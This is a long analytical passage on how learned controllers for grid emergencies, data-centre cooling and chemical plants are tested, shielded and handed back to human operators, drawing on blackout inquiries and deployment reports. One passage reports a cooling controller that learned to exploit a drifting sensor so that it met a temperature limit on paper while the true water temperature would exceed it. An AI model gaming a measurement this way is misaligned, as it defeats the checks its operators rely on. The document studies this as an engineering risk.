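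Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that their learned scheme acted sooner and more effectively than a traditional relay. The result is plausible, since a neural network can adjust how much load it sheds and a relay cannot. The comparison does not show which is more dependable in service. A controller that reads voltages from many substations needs communication links that keep working during the emergency, while a relay needs only its own measurement.

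Several teams tested their controllers on faults they had left out of training. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, reported that their controller handled such faults on the 39-bus grid. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, trained a controller to adapt quickly to new conditions on a 300-bus grid, where it did better than other learned controllers and a method that plans ahead using a grid model. These tests are useful, but an unseen fault can be an ordinary short circuit in a new place, which is much easier to handle than a new kind of emergency.

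In another 300-bus experiment, from *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the controller can shed up to 20 percent of the load at each of 34 buses every 0.1 seconds. Even if it could choose only between 0 and 20 percent at each bus, it would have 17 billion options at every step. During training it also received the location, start time and duration of the fault. On a real grid, another system would have to supply that information correctly within a fraction of a second.

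PNNL then tried to bring the approach to full-sized grids. PNNL (2019) announced a project with Google, the software company V&R Energy and the utility PacifiCorp to adapt the method to systems as large as the western US grid. The final report, PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), describes tests on a synthetic 2,000-bus grid of Texas and a real-world system of 20,000 buses. The team also analysed 1,459 snapshots of power flows on the western grid and used a sampling method to pick representative ones. (On the example grid of 3,000 elements, simulating every pair of outages for that many snapshots would take one computer 208 years.)

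HADREC could switch from its neural network to rule-based control when it rated the rules as more reliable for the conditions. The team tested this combination on 110 cases from the Texas grid, including 20 extreme faults, and reported that it met the project's targets, which called for at least 10 extreme faults not included in training.

Twenty extreme faults are a small sample. Even if the controller handled all of them, and they were drawn at random from the extreme faults that actually occur, the formula for failure-free tests would give 95 percent confidence only that it fails in fewer than 14 percent of such faults. On PacifiCorp's models and data, PNNL reported improvements of about 20 percent in response time and 70 percent in the amount of generation tripped over current industrial practice. These results are promising for typical performance but provide little evidence about how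 often the controller would fail badly.

### Grid2Op and the competitions

RTE, the French grid operator, built an open-source simulator called Grid2Op and used it for a series of competitions called *Learning to Run a Power Network*. Organisers ran each entry on hidden scenarios and scored it on operating costs, with a large penalty for a blackout. One later competition also scored the alarms that entries sent to human operators.

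Grid2Op tests a slower kind of control than load shedding. Every five minutes, a controller can rearrange the connections inside substations, switch lines, or change the output of generators. A line that stays overloaded for more than two steps disconnects. The run ends if the grid cannot supply all its load or if part of the grid is cut off, so a controller cannot practise disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. Five-minute steps are also too long to capture a collapse like Spain's, which took less than half a minute.

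Some scenarios include an "opponent" that disconnects lines at random without warning, and the controller must wait several steps before reconnecting them. Random attacks are a weak way to look for rare failures. Suppose a grid has 186 lines and the loss of one of them would defeat the controller. If the opponent picks lines with equal probability, there is a 58 percent chance that 100 attacks will all miss that line. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing each outage individually instead, or using an opponent designed to defeat the particular controller under test.

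Their work turns Grid2Op into a standard set of tasks, because competition results were hard to compare. Entrants had given their controllers different measurements and short lists of permitted actions, often without explaining their choices. A low operating cost could therefore result from a well-chosen list as much as from good learning. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) adds that the competition controllers do well in normal conditions but often fail after rare outages or on unfamiliar grids.

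Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms on four grids. Each score below is the average share of a simulated month for which the best algorithm kept the grid running. The first two columns are for controllers that switch lines and rearrange substations, with the shortest list of actions.

| Grid | Learned control alone | With hand-written rules | Learned control of generators |
|---|---|---|---|
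| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Under one rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity. A second rule adds a step: once the danger has passed, the controller returns the substations to their original layout, one at a time. These rules helped every algorithm on almost every grid, but on the larger grids even the best combination of algorithm and rule lasted only about nine days on average.

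The researchers used basic algorithms and limited each training run to 48 hours on ordinary processors, so these scores are not an upper limit on what AI can do. They do show that success on a 14-substation grid is weak evidence of success on a larger one.

Penalties for unsafe behaviour did not make the controllers safer. When the researchers added limits on overloads and lost load to the training on the smallest grid, the resulting controller kept the grid running for less time and had more severe overloads than controllers trained without the limits.

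The short lists of actions may also omit some that are needed in rare emergencies. A single substation on the larger grids can have more than 65,000 possible layouts, so the researchers ranked actions by how long the grid survived in simulations and kept the best. An action that is useless on most days but essential in one unusual emergency could rank too low to be kept.

### Whether a shield makes learned control safe

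Training cannot guarantee safe behaviour, so some researchers add a runtime shield, a separate check that blocks or replaces an action if a model predicts that the action would break a limit. The shield resembles the simple backup at Sizewell B. If it stops every dangerous action, nobody needs to prove that the neural network is safe.

Malik tested a shield in Grid2Op. The learned policy proposes an action, and the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing. The table shows averages over 20 runs on a 14-bus grid. Each run had a forced line outage and lasted at most 200 steps.

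| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 24 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The two-level controller picks from a short list of simple actions. Its shield blocked only one action in every four runs, so most of its advantage over the other shielded controller must have come from how it chose actions.

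In the second row of the table, the busiest line reached an average of 114 percent of its limit with the shield in place. This contradicts Malik's claim that the shield enforces safety regardless of the quality of the learned part. A shield can reject a bad action, but after an outage there may be no good action available, and doing nothing may leave a line overloaded.

The results on a larger grid are weaker evidence for the shield. All the controllers, including the one with no shield, survived all 200 steps, so the test was too easy to separate them. Malik also describes the grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another. These figures match two different grids in the list that Marchesini and colleagues published.

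A shield can also approve an unsafe action if its model is wrong. Suppose it predicts that an action will load a line to 97 percent of its limit. If the real flow is 5 percent higher than predicted, the line will be overloaded, at about 102 percent of its limit. Malik's experiments could not reveal this weakness because the shield made its predictions with the same simulator that served as the grid. A real grid would differ from the simulator, as planners found when solar plants tripped in ways their models had left out.

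Other errors come from what the shield does not check. Malik's shield checks only one step ahead, so it can approve an action that causes trouble several steps later. It also evaluates actions mainly by how heavily they load the lines, so a shield like it would have allowed an action that relieved the lines in Spain but raised the voltage.

If developers train a controller and build its shield with the same simulator, the two may fail together, as two software protection systems in a reactor may. The controller may learn an action that works only because of an error in the simulator, and the shield will allow it because of the same error.

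Shields are still useful. Malik's shield tripled the simple controller's average survival time, and engineers can inspect a shield's rules more easily than a neural network. Chen and colleagues describe a more cautious design, which compares its predictions with what happens and takes control sooner when the two differ. But a shield supports a safety claim only to the extent that someone has tested its model in the conditions where it would have to act.

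### Checking predictions as the grid changes

A controller can push the grid into conditions where a fast model no longer works. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, examines this problem for the N-1 rule, which requires that the loss of any one line not overload another. Checking every line with a full calculation takes too long to repeat after each action, so operators use a quick estimate to decide which outages to leave out of the full calculation.

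Manoharan of EPRI used a heavily loaded 1,354-bus grid to test several ways of choosing which outages to skip. The aim was for no more than 15 percent of the skipped outages to be dangerous.

| Method | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Outages fully calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Quick estimate | 33.5% | 1% |
| Quick estimate with a 10 percent margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Cut-off based on past data | 67.1% | Under 1% |
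| Full calculation of the worst-ranked outages | 6.8% | 47% |
| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

The safety margin did not help because the quick estimate was badly wrong for many outages. In one set of stressed conditions where every outage was dangerous, the estimate predicted no overload for 97 percent of them.

In the random audit, the program first uses the quick estimate to give each outage a danger score. It then picks a random sample of outages, ignoring the scores, and runs the full calculation on them. From these results it finds the highest score below which, with 90 percent confidence, no more than 15 percent of outages are dangerous. Finally, it runs the full calculation on every outage above that score and skips the rest.

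If none of the audited outages below the cut-off are dangerous, supporting the claim requires at least ln(0.1) / ln(0.85) audited outages, or 15 after rounding up. This is the same formula as for failure-free tests. Manoharan's program tries eight sample sizes and picks the one that requires the least work, which gives it more chances of a lucky result, so it needs 27 audited outages.

The guarantee holds even when the quick estimate is poor, because the audit then finds more dangerous outages and the program calculates more of them in full. On three test grids, the method avoided between 29 and 75 percent of the full calculations. It avoided only 16 percent on a 300-bus grid run by a controller that minimised cost and ignored N-1 security. That controller had raised the share of dangerous outages from 30 to 61 percent.

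This method is more trustworthy than a shield that relies on one fast model, but its guarantee is limited. Up to 15 percent of the skipped outages may still be dangerous, and the method does not identify which. With the limit set at 1 percent, it had to calculate every outage on the two smaller grids. It also covers only overloads after a single outage, not voltage problems, and assumes the full calculation is correct. Random audits are also poor at finding rare dangers. If one in 1,000 skipped outages would be catastrophic, a sample of 27 has less than a 3 percent chance of including it. Manoharan has not yet tested the method with a learned controller.

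### What a proof about a neural network covers

Neural-network verification applies mathematical proof to every input in a chosen range. The method is easiest to follow with a tiny network that decides what fraction of load to shed:

**load shed = max(0, 0.9 − V) − 9 × max(0, 0.7 − V)**

V is the voltage as a fraction of normal. The network sheds 10 percent of load at a voltage of 0.8 and 20 percent at 0.7, as it should. But below 0.7 the second term grows quickly, and below 0.675 the result is negative, so the network sheds nothing when the voltage is lowest. A tester who tried 0.85, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 would find no fault.

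Suppose engineers want to prove that the network sheds at least 5 percent of load at every voltage from 0.6 to 0.85. A verification program splits this range at 0.7, where the second term switches on. The formula is a straight line within each part, so the program only needs to check the endpoints of each part. The part from 0.7 to 0.85 passes. At 0.6 the result is 0.3 − 0.9, or −0.6, so the proof fails and the program reports 0.6 as a counterexample.

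Real neural networks are much harder to verify. One with 100 such terms and many inputs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of terms switched on and off. Solvers can rule out most of these in groups, but the computation still grows quickly with the size of the network. By 2020, researchers had obtained worst-case guarantees for neural networks that schedule generators on test grids of up to 300 buses. Those grids are far smaller than HADREC's 20,000-bus system, and scheduling generators is simpler than controlling an emergency as it unfolds.

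Verification is also useful for neural networks that replace a slow grid simulator. Sandia National Laboratories' *Resilience Enhancements through Deep Learning Yields* warns that optimisation programs can exploit these networks' prediction errors. A program that searches for the cheapest safe setting will tend to pick one that the network wrongly predicts to be safe, so a small average error does not ensure that the chosen setting is safe.

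As with other software, a proof about a neural network covers only the network's own behavior. To prove that shedding load restores the voltage, engineers would also need a correct model of how the grid's motors, generators and relays respond.

### Use on live grids

None of these projects gave a learned emergency controller direct control of a live grid. PNNL (2021) presented HADREC as a decision-support tool, which leaves operators to respond to the emergency. The project's later tests used PacifiCorp's models and data but did not operate its circuit breakers.

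Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that learned controllers are rarely applied directly to real power grids, partly because small differences between a simulation and the real system can disrupt them. Cassiadoro and colleagues had earlier found that most machine-learning methods proposed for grids were never put into use. Control-room staff want tools that they can override, and developers often have not tested their methods in adverse conditions. Some grids run automatic software, such as a Siemens package that adjusts equipment as solar plants and customers connect, but it is designed for efficiency rather than emergency control.

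By July 2026, Manoharan was saying that utilities were beginning to adopt learned controllers, but had not named one that handles emergencies. A utility could be running a trial it has not made public. The published evidence supports using these controllers to advise operators but is still too limited to justify letting one shed load on its own. Learned controllers already run equipment directly in some cooling and chemical plants, where a mistake is easier to contain.

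## Learned controllers in working cooling and chemical plants

In 2018 Google let a learned controller run the cooling in several of its data centres. Since 2022 another has controlled two valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant. Engineers confined both to a limited range of conditions and kept the older control and safety systems in place for conditions outside that range, so the published results mostly cover normal operation.

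### From advice to direct control at Google

Servers turn electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) described a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that recommended how to run this equipment. Its developers trained a group of neural networks on past sensor readings to predict the data centre's energy use relative to that of its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break any limits. Google claimed that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

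Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system act directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. A program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperature that would follow from different actions.
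3. The program discards actions that would break the operators' safety limits, and any whose effects it is too unsure of.
4. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

The local check protects against faults in the cloud software, but it can't catch an action that is within the listed limits yet wrong for the conditions. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, with the older rule-based control as a backup. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time.

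Google kept the AI to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. The company says that savings grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later, and that it planned to widen the range. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system gave up control or how well those handovers went.

Whether this was reinforcement learning is disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source, since the published description also fits ordinary predictive control. The difference matters little for testing, because either kind of controller makes choices that depend on a model fitted to data.

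### Trials in two commercial buildings

A later trial by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane is much better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of 9 percent at a university and 13 percent at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling needs. The companies were still judging their own product, but this comparison is fairer than Google's earlier one, which used past performance as the baseline.

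Every five minutes, the controller considered up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each combination, and the controller kept only those that met this condition for every limit on a sensor reading:

**average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit**

Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 45°F (7°C), and the networks predict 44.5°F on average. The controller adds the standard deviation of their predictions to that average. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the total is 44.8°F and the action passes. If it is 0.8°F, the total is 45.3°F and the controller rejects the action. This margin is thin, because if the prediction errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, an action that only just passed would break the limit about 16 percent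 of the time. The networks also learn from the same data, so their predictions can be close together and all be wrong.

Early versions of the model often ignored the settings altogether. The rule-based controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so the past data contained little about their effects. The model still predicted well from the other sensor readings, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. The team found the fault by checking the model against a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew, for example that running too many chillers when little cooling is needed wastes energy. These tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

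Luo and colleagues list six practical difficulties:

| Difficulty | Example | One response |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | About 300 readings a day, and no accurate simulator | Tests of known relationships |
| Complicated limits | 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, some in conflict | Relaxing limits with Trane's help |
| Changing equipment | Chillers get dirty and sensors drift | Checking and cleaning the data |
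| Little time | A decision due within a minute of new readings | Searching fewer combinations |
| Different operating modes | In cold weather, some plants can cool without running compressors | Ignoring settings that don't apply |
| Fast and slow effects | Water flow changes in minutes, but chillers must not switch more than once in two hours | Hand-written rules for the number of chillers |

The controller also came to depend on sensor drift. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor used to check the 45°F limit, and the controller learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at exactly 45°F. But if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2°F over the limit until the controller adapted.

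The savings were smallest in hot weather with heavy cooling needs, when the equipment was running near full capacity and the controller had few choices. An emergency such as a failed chiller would reduce those choices further.

### Two valves on a distillation column

The column at Yokkaichi, Japan, separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat, and as little steam, as possible. Conventional automatic control could not do this, so the operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article appeared in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the AI. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when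 the business became ENEOS Materials.

Yokogawa (2022) describes how the two companies prepared the controller. They built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller in it with reinforcement learning. Training took about 30 trials, according to a Yokogawa executive's article in Chemical Processing, *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Engineers then checked the controller against past operating data and live readings. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

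One listed check was how the controller behaved when problems had occurred in the past, but Yokogawa's announcement does not give the result. Such a check is also limited because past data can show which valve settings the AI would have chosen, but not how the column would have responded to them.

The AI then ran the two valves from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. The target was 30 days, and the run ended when the plant closed for planned maintenance. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

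The plant kept all its emergency protections outside the AI, including alarms, interlocks (which block unsafe operations) and separate safety systems. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules also limited what the AI could do, and it worked within 5 percent of the target liquid level.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the controller used 40 percent less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

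That record may cover more than one controller. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa's later account says a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day run. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. Even so, as with the software at the Darlington nuclear plant, evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next.

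### Newer deployments and abnormal conditions

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI controllers were running a unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company introduced them in three phases, after training and evaluating them on a simulator. It reports that the unit uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. The only disturbances it mentions are changes in "ambient condition", such as the weather. It does not describe an equipment failure or a shutdown, or how the controllers would respond to one.

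Another AI system has run a crude-oil distillation unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery since January 2024, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). This is a much larger task than controlling the two valves at Yokkaichi. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists 24 main factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor, and claims better stability and efficiency than manual operation.

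Such controllers may soon be common. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its plant control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). The AI runs inside the same controller as the ordinary control loops, according to *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news digest from Le Fil IA. According to the same digest, under the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, a system that only optimises a process is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Plant owners would therefore have to work out what happens when the AI fails.

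*Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), connects AI evaluation to established hazard studies. In one common type, called HAZOP, a team goes through a plant and asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure were too high or too low. For Yokkaichi, the team could ask what would happen if the AI opened both valves fully. The answer depends on the plant and its safety systems, so engineers can find it without predicting what the AI will do.

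### How much the good record proves

A record without failures is little evidence of how a controller handles emergencies if few occurred. If a distillation column has a serious emergency once a year on average, there is a 91 percent chance that a 35-day run will not include one. If emergencies come once in ten years on average, there is a 67 percent chance that even a four-year run will not include one. If one had occurred at Yokkaichi, the interlocks and shutdown system were there to deal with it, so a safe outcome would be evidence mainly about them.

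Keeping the AI out of emergencies is a good design choice for these plants. The owner can base the safety case on simple equipment that engineers can test, and the AI can still save energy on ordinary days. But the AI affects safety because it can cause emergencies. Suppose a plant needs its shutdown system once in ten years, and the system fails one time in 100. The plant then has an unprotected emergency about once in 1,000 years. If the AI makes one extra mistake a year that the shutdown system has to correct, unprotected emergencies happen about once in 91 years. An AI that keeps the process steadier than operators did would instead make the plant need its shutdown system less often.

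The tested range is also hard to define. Splitting each of the 50 measurements in the cooling trials into just "high" and "low" would give about a million billion combinations, but a month of data contains around 10,000 examples. So a combination can be new even when every reading is within its usual range. The uncertainty filter is meant to detect such cases, but nobody has shown how reliably it does so in a real emergency.

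### When control returns during a disturbance

The main drawback of this design is that the AI is most likely to give up control when the plant is already in trouble. In the cooling trials, the rule-based system took back control if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could find no permitted action. Both conditions are more likely after equipment fails.

The older system may also have less time to respond when it takes over from the AI. Suppose cooling water must stay below 50°F, and it warms by 0.5°F a minute after a chiller fails. A cautious rule-based controller that kept the water at 43°F would have 14 minutes to respond. An AI that saved energy by keeping it at 45°F would leave only 10, and if it reads the sensors every five minutes, half of that time could pass before it detects the failure. Engineers can reduce this risk by setting the AI's limits so that the older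 system always has enough time to recover.

Google's system transfers control to the backup smoothly to avoid sudden changes. This protects equipment in normal operation, but in an emergency the backup may need to make a sudden change. At Yokkaichi, the fallback is the plant's normal control system. Before the AI was installed, operators using that system set the two valves by hand, and they would have to resume doing so while already busy with the disturbance.

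Companies could test these transfers deliberately. The daily alternation in the cooling trials exercised the backup regularly, but on a schedule rather than in response to failures. Luo and colleagues left the two hours after each changeover out of their results so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's score. That was sensible for measuring energy, but those hours held the best evidence of how well the transfers worked. For a more demanding test, engineers could fail a chiller or close a valve in a simulator, force the AI to give up control at different moments, and measure how close the plant comes to its limits. They could then repeat the milder cases on the real plant.

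Handing control back to a backup works for cooling because the backup usually has minutes to act. Load shedding has to happen within a fraction of a second, and operators could not keep a learned controller for that job out of emergencies, because it would be needed only then.

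## Handing an emergency to human operators

When an automatic controller reaches its limits, the usual fallback is a person in a control room, who needs time to respond. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, only 30 seconds passed between the first large trip and the blackout. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) treat 35 minutes as the ideal warning for a grid operator who has to study a problem before acting, and count a warning in the last 10 minutes as too late.

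### How much time an operator needs

A handover can work only if:

**time available ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act**

Suppose an operator takes 1 minute to notice an alarm, 5 to find the cause, 2 to agree on a response and 2 to switch the equipment, for a total of 10 minutes. A better display could shorten the search for the cause, but even an operator who found the cause immediately would need 5 minutes.

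| Emergency | Time available | What staff could do |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | About 0.1 seconds | Nothing |
| Island that suddenly loses a quarter of its supply | About 1 second | Nothing |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025, from the start of the steady voltage rise | 87 seconds | Little that they had not prepared |
| Ohio, 2003, from the first 345 kV line lost to the Sammis-Star trip | 1 hour | Disconnect some customers |
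| North Macedonia, 2025, from the first transformer trip | 2.5 hours | Rearrange the grid, with the right equipment |

Operators can manage slow overloads, call up reserves and restore supply, but they cannot take over fault clearing, load shedding or the control of a fast voltage rise. Spain left part of its control of fast voltage rises to operators, and ENTSO-E found that they could not connect the remaining shunt reactors in time because manual switching took too long.

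For the fast tasks, people can still decide beforehand what the automatic equipment should do and how much margin the grid should keep. EPRI suggests running grids with larger margins, which would give operators more time, until control-room tools and training improve.

### Ohio, 2003: alarms that stopped without warning

FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had enough time to act on 14 August 2003, but they did not know they needed to. Their alarm software failed at 14:14. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, NERC's 2004 report, found that the company's computer support staff did not notice the failure for at least 40 minutes. When they did notice, they did not tell the operators, and they had no formal procedure for doing so. They also did not fully test the computer system's critical functions after restoring it.

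The first of three 345 kV lines tripped at 15:05. NERC concluded that operators could have found this outage soon afterwards if they had known about the alarm failure, because other displays still worked. Since they didn't know, the lack of alarms made the grid look healthy.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* criticises FirstEnergy for lacking procedures to ensure that operators knew whether their monitoring tools were working. The company also did not routinely use an effective contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if the grid lost another element. This could have warned the operators even without alarms. In the letter accompanying its final report, the task force (2004) wrote that the blackout could have been prevented and called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties.

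A simple safeguard is to send a test alarm through the whole system every minute and have a separate device sound if it does not arrive. This could have cut the 40 minutes to about one. The test alarm has to pass through the same software as a real one, because checking only that the computer is on would not detect a failure like FirstEnergy's. A company can test this safeguard by stopping the alarm software during a drill and timing how long the operators take to notice.

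### Spain, 2025: too many actions to follow

On the morning of 28 April 2025, Red Eléctrica's operators took more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage, mostly on shunt reactors and transmission lines, according to EPRI. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours.

In one 10-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected 5 lines and changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link twice. These 24 actions averaged one every 25 seconds. Software that checks the grid every five minutes would miss about 12 actions between runs. Some effects are delayed because transformers and customers' equipment on local networks take time to adjust. Operators therefore usually wait between actions to see the effect of each one, although EPRI accepts that rapid switching can be unavoidable in an emergency.

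According to pv magazine, ENTSO-E's panel found that the operators also could not see in real time how far the reactive power from generators fell short of what the grid required. EPRI could not establish which analysis tools the control room had or what those tools showed that day, because the public investigations do not cover this.

Another problem was the operators' authority. Endesa gave EPRI recordings of calls between control rooms, in which the transmission operators discussed a shortage of power stations able to control voltage in the south. They said the market's merit order, which ranks power stations by price, made it harder to get more. The recordings do not show whether the operators believed they could override the merit order.

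EPRI asks why the operators chose a gas-fired plant instead of hydroelectric stations, which start faster. Many hydroelectric stations had disconnected that morning in response to market prices. The operators had time to decide to bring them back, though the final half minute was too short for anyone to make decisions.

The chief executives of Iberdrola and Endesa, which paid for EPRI's review, told a Spanish Senate committee in February 2026 that Red Eléctrica alone was responsible (Ara, *Endesa and Iberdrola again point the finger at Red Eléctrica*, 2026). This bias is unlikely to have affected the list of switching actions, which EPRI adapted from ENTSO-E's factual report. The evidence on authority is weaker because it relies on recordings that one of the two companies supplied.

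Red Eléctrica (2026) says that it "did not fail" and that the European panel's final report confirms this. Its director of operations has also defended the protocols for damping the swings, according to Ara. But the company's summary of the panel's findings omits the manually operated reactors, which the panel lists among the causes.

Spain has since somewhat reduced its dependence on manual switching. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) reports that plants totalling 12,500 MW were providing a new voltage-control service by April 2026, 4,500 MW of it from renewable, cogeneration and waste plants.

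### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder for people. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it cannot cope.
2. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, so designers add automatic alarms. Someone then has to notice if the alarms fail.
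3. Skills and knowledge fade without use, and an operator who only monitors gets little practice.
4. The machine needs help when conditions are unusual, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment.
5. The most reliable automatic systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene least often.

FirstEnergy's alarm failure illustrates the second step, and a simple calculation supports the third. If a control room has one serious emergency every ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face one about every 50 years, which is longer than a career.

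Spain fits the argument less well because its operators had plenty of practice at switching reactors and lines. The grid, however, had changed. EPRI points out that experienced operators learned their jobs on grids dominated by large spinning generators, which often gave early signs of trouble. Grids with many inverters can fail with much less warning. Practice on the older kind of grid may make operators confident in a response that no longer works.

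Repeated near misses can have a similar effect. EPRI describes "normalization of deviance", in which operators become less sensitive to violations of limits because earlier ones did no serious harm. Spain had years of high voltages before the blackout, but EPRI offers no direct evidence of what Spain's operators thought about them.

### Whether simulators can supply the practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly control the process by hand or, where this is impractical, practise on a simulator. On a simulator, a crew can face several emergencies in a day and make mistakes safely. Nuclear operators already rely on this method, and international standards specify how accurate their simulators must be.

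North American grid operators are tested and certified to a common standard, but Europe has no equivalent. According to EPRI, some European operators rely entirely on training at work, while others use simulators that cannot reproduce the fast behaviour of modern grids. EPRI wants a common standard for Europe too, since a mistake in one country can affect the whole interconnected grid.

A common certificate would set a minimum level of knowledge, but it would not fix a poor simulator. If a crew trains on a model in which solar plants never trip on high voltage, it could learn to damp a power swing by connecting lines quickly, without learning that the resulting voltage rise can trip plants. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well as responses to particular faults.

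The way trainers present an emergency also matters. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well when each event came as it did in training, but their responses were worse and varied much more when the same events came unexpectedly.

The study is small and concerns aircraft, but it supports a limited case for simulators. Pilots learned the correct response through practice, but the predictable sessions did not teach them to recognise when it was needed. Grid exercises should therefore hide the time and type of the emergency, and some should contain no emergency.

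### What a testable handover specifies

A specification that says only "the operator will take over" is too vague to test. The table gives a fuller example, for a controller that manages slow overloads on transmission lines.

| Part of the handover | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The controller predicts an overload that it cannot remove | Replay past overloads and count missed and false warnings |
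| Warning time | At least 15 minutes | Measure the shortest warning, as well as the average |
| Information shown | The line, the forecast, recent actions and any failed tools | Cut off one data feed and see whether staff notice |
| Authority | The shift supervisor may start any available power station, whatever its price | Run a drill in which the right action is expensive |
| Default if nobody answers | After 5 minutes, the controller reduces generation feeding the line | Leave the warning unanswered |
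| Return to automatic control | The supervisor checks the settings and hands back control after 10 stable minutes | Create a second fault just after the return |

The controller's default action when no one answers needs the most care, because the operators may be dealing with another problem. The action also has to stay safe as conditions change. For example, Spain's direct-current link to France kept exporting power while the grid was collapsing. A rule that stopped exports when the frequency fell below a set level would have needed no decision from operators in those last seconds, although it would probably not have prevented the blackout.

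Britain's outage of 9 August 2019 shows why rules on authority need to be tested. Network companies were required to wait for the grid operator's instruction before reconnecting customers, but two companies owned by UK Power Networks did not wait. Ofgem attributes the early reconnection to how the companies had configured their operational systems, and warns that it could have jeopardised the recovery. The two companies agreed to pay £1.5 million. A drill that included those systems could have exposed the problem, but checking that staff knew the rule would not have.

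The Hornsea 1 wind farm also began restarting two of its sections without coordinating with the grid operator. It had not directly told the operator about its loss of output. Control-room staff were therefore trying to balance the grid without knowing about changes that other companies were making to it.

As with handbacks in cooling plants, tests of these handovers should start from a disturbed state.

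### A competition that scored warnings

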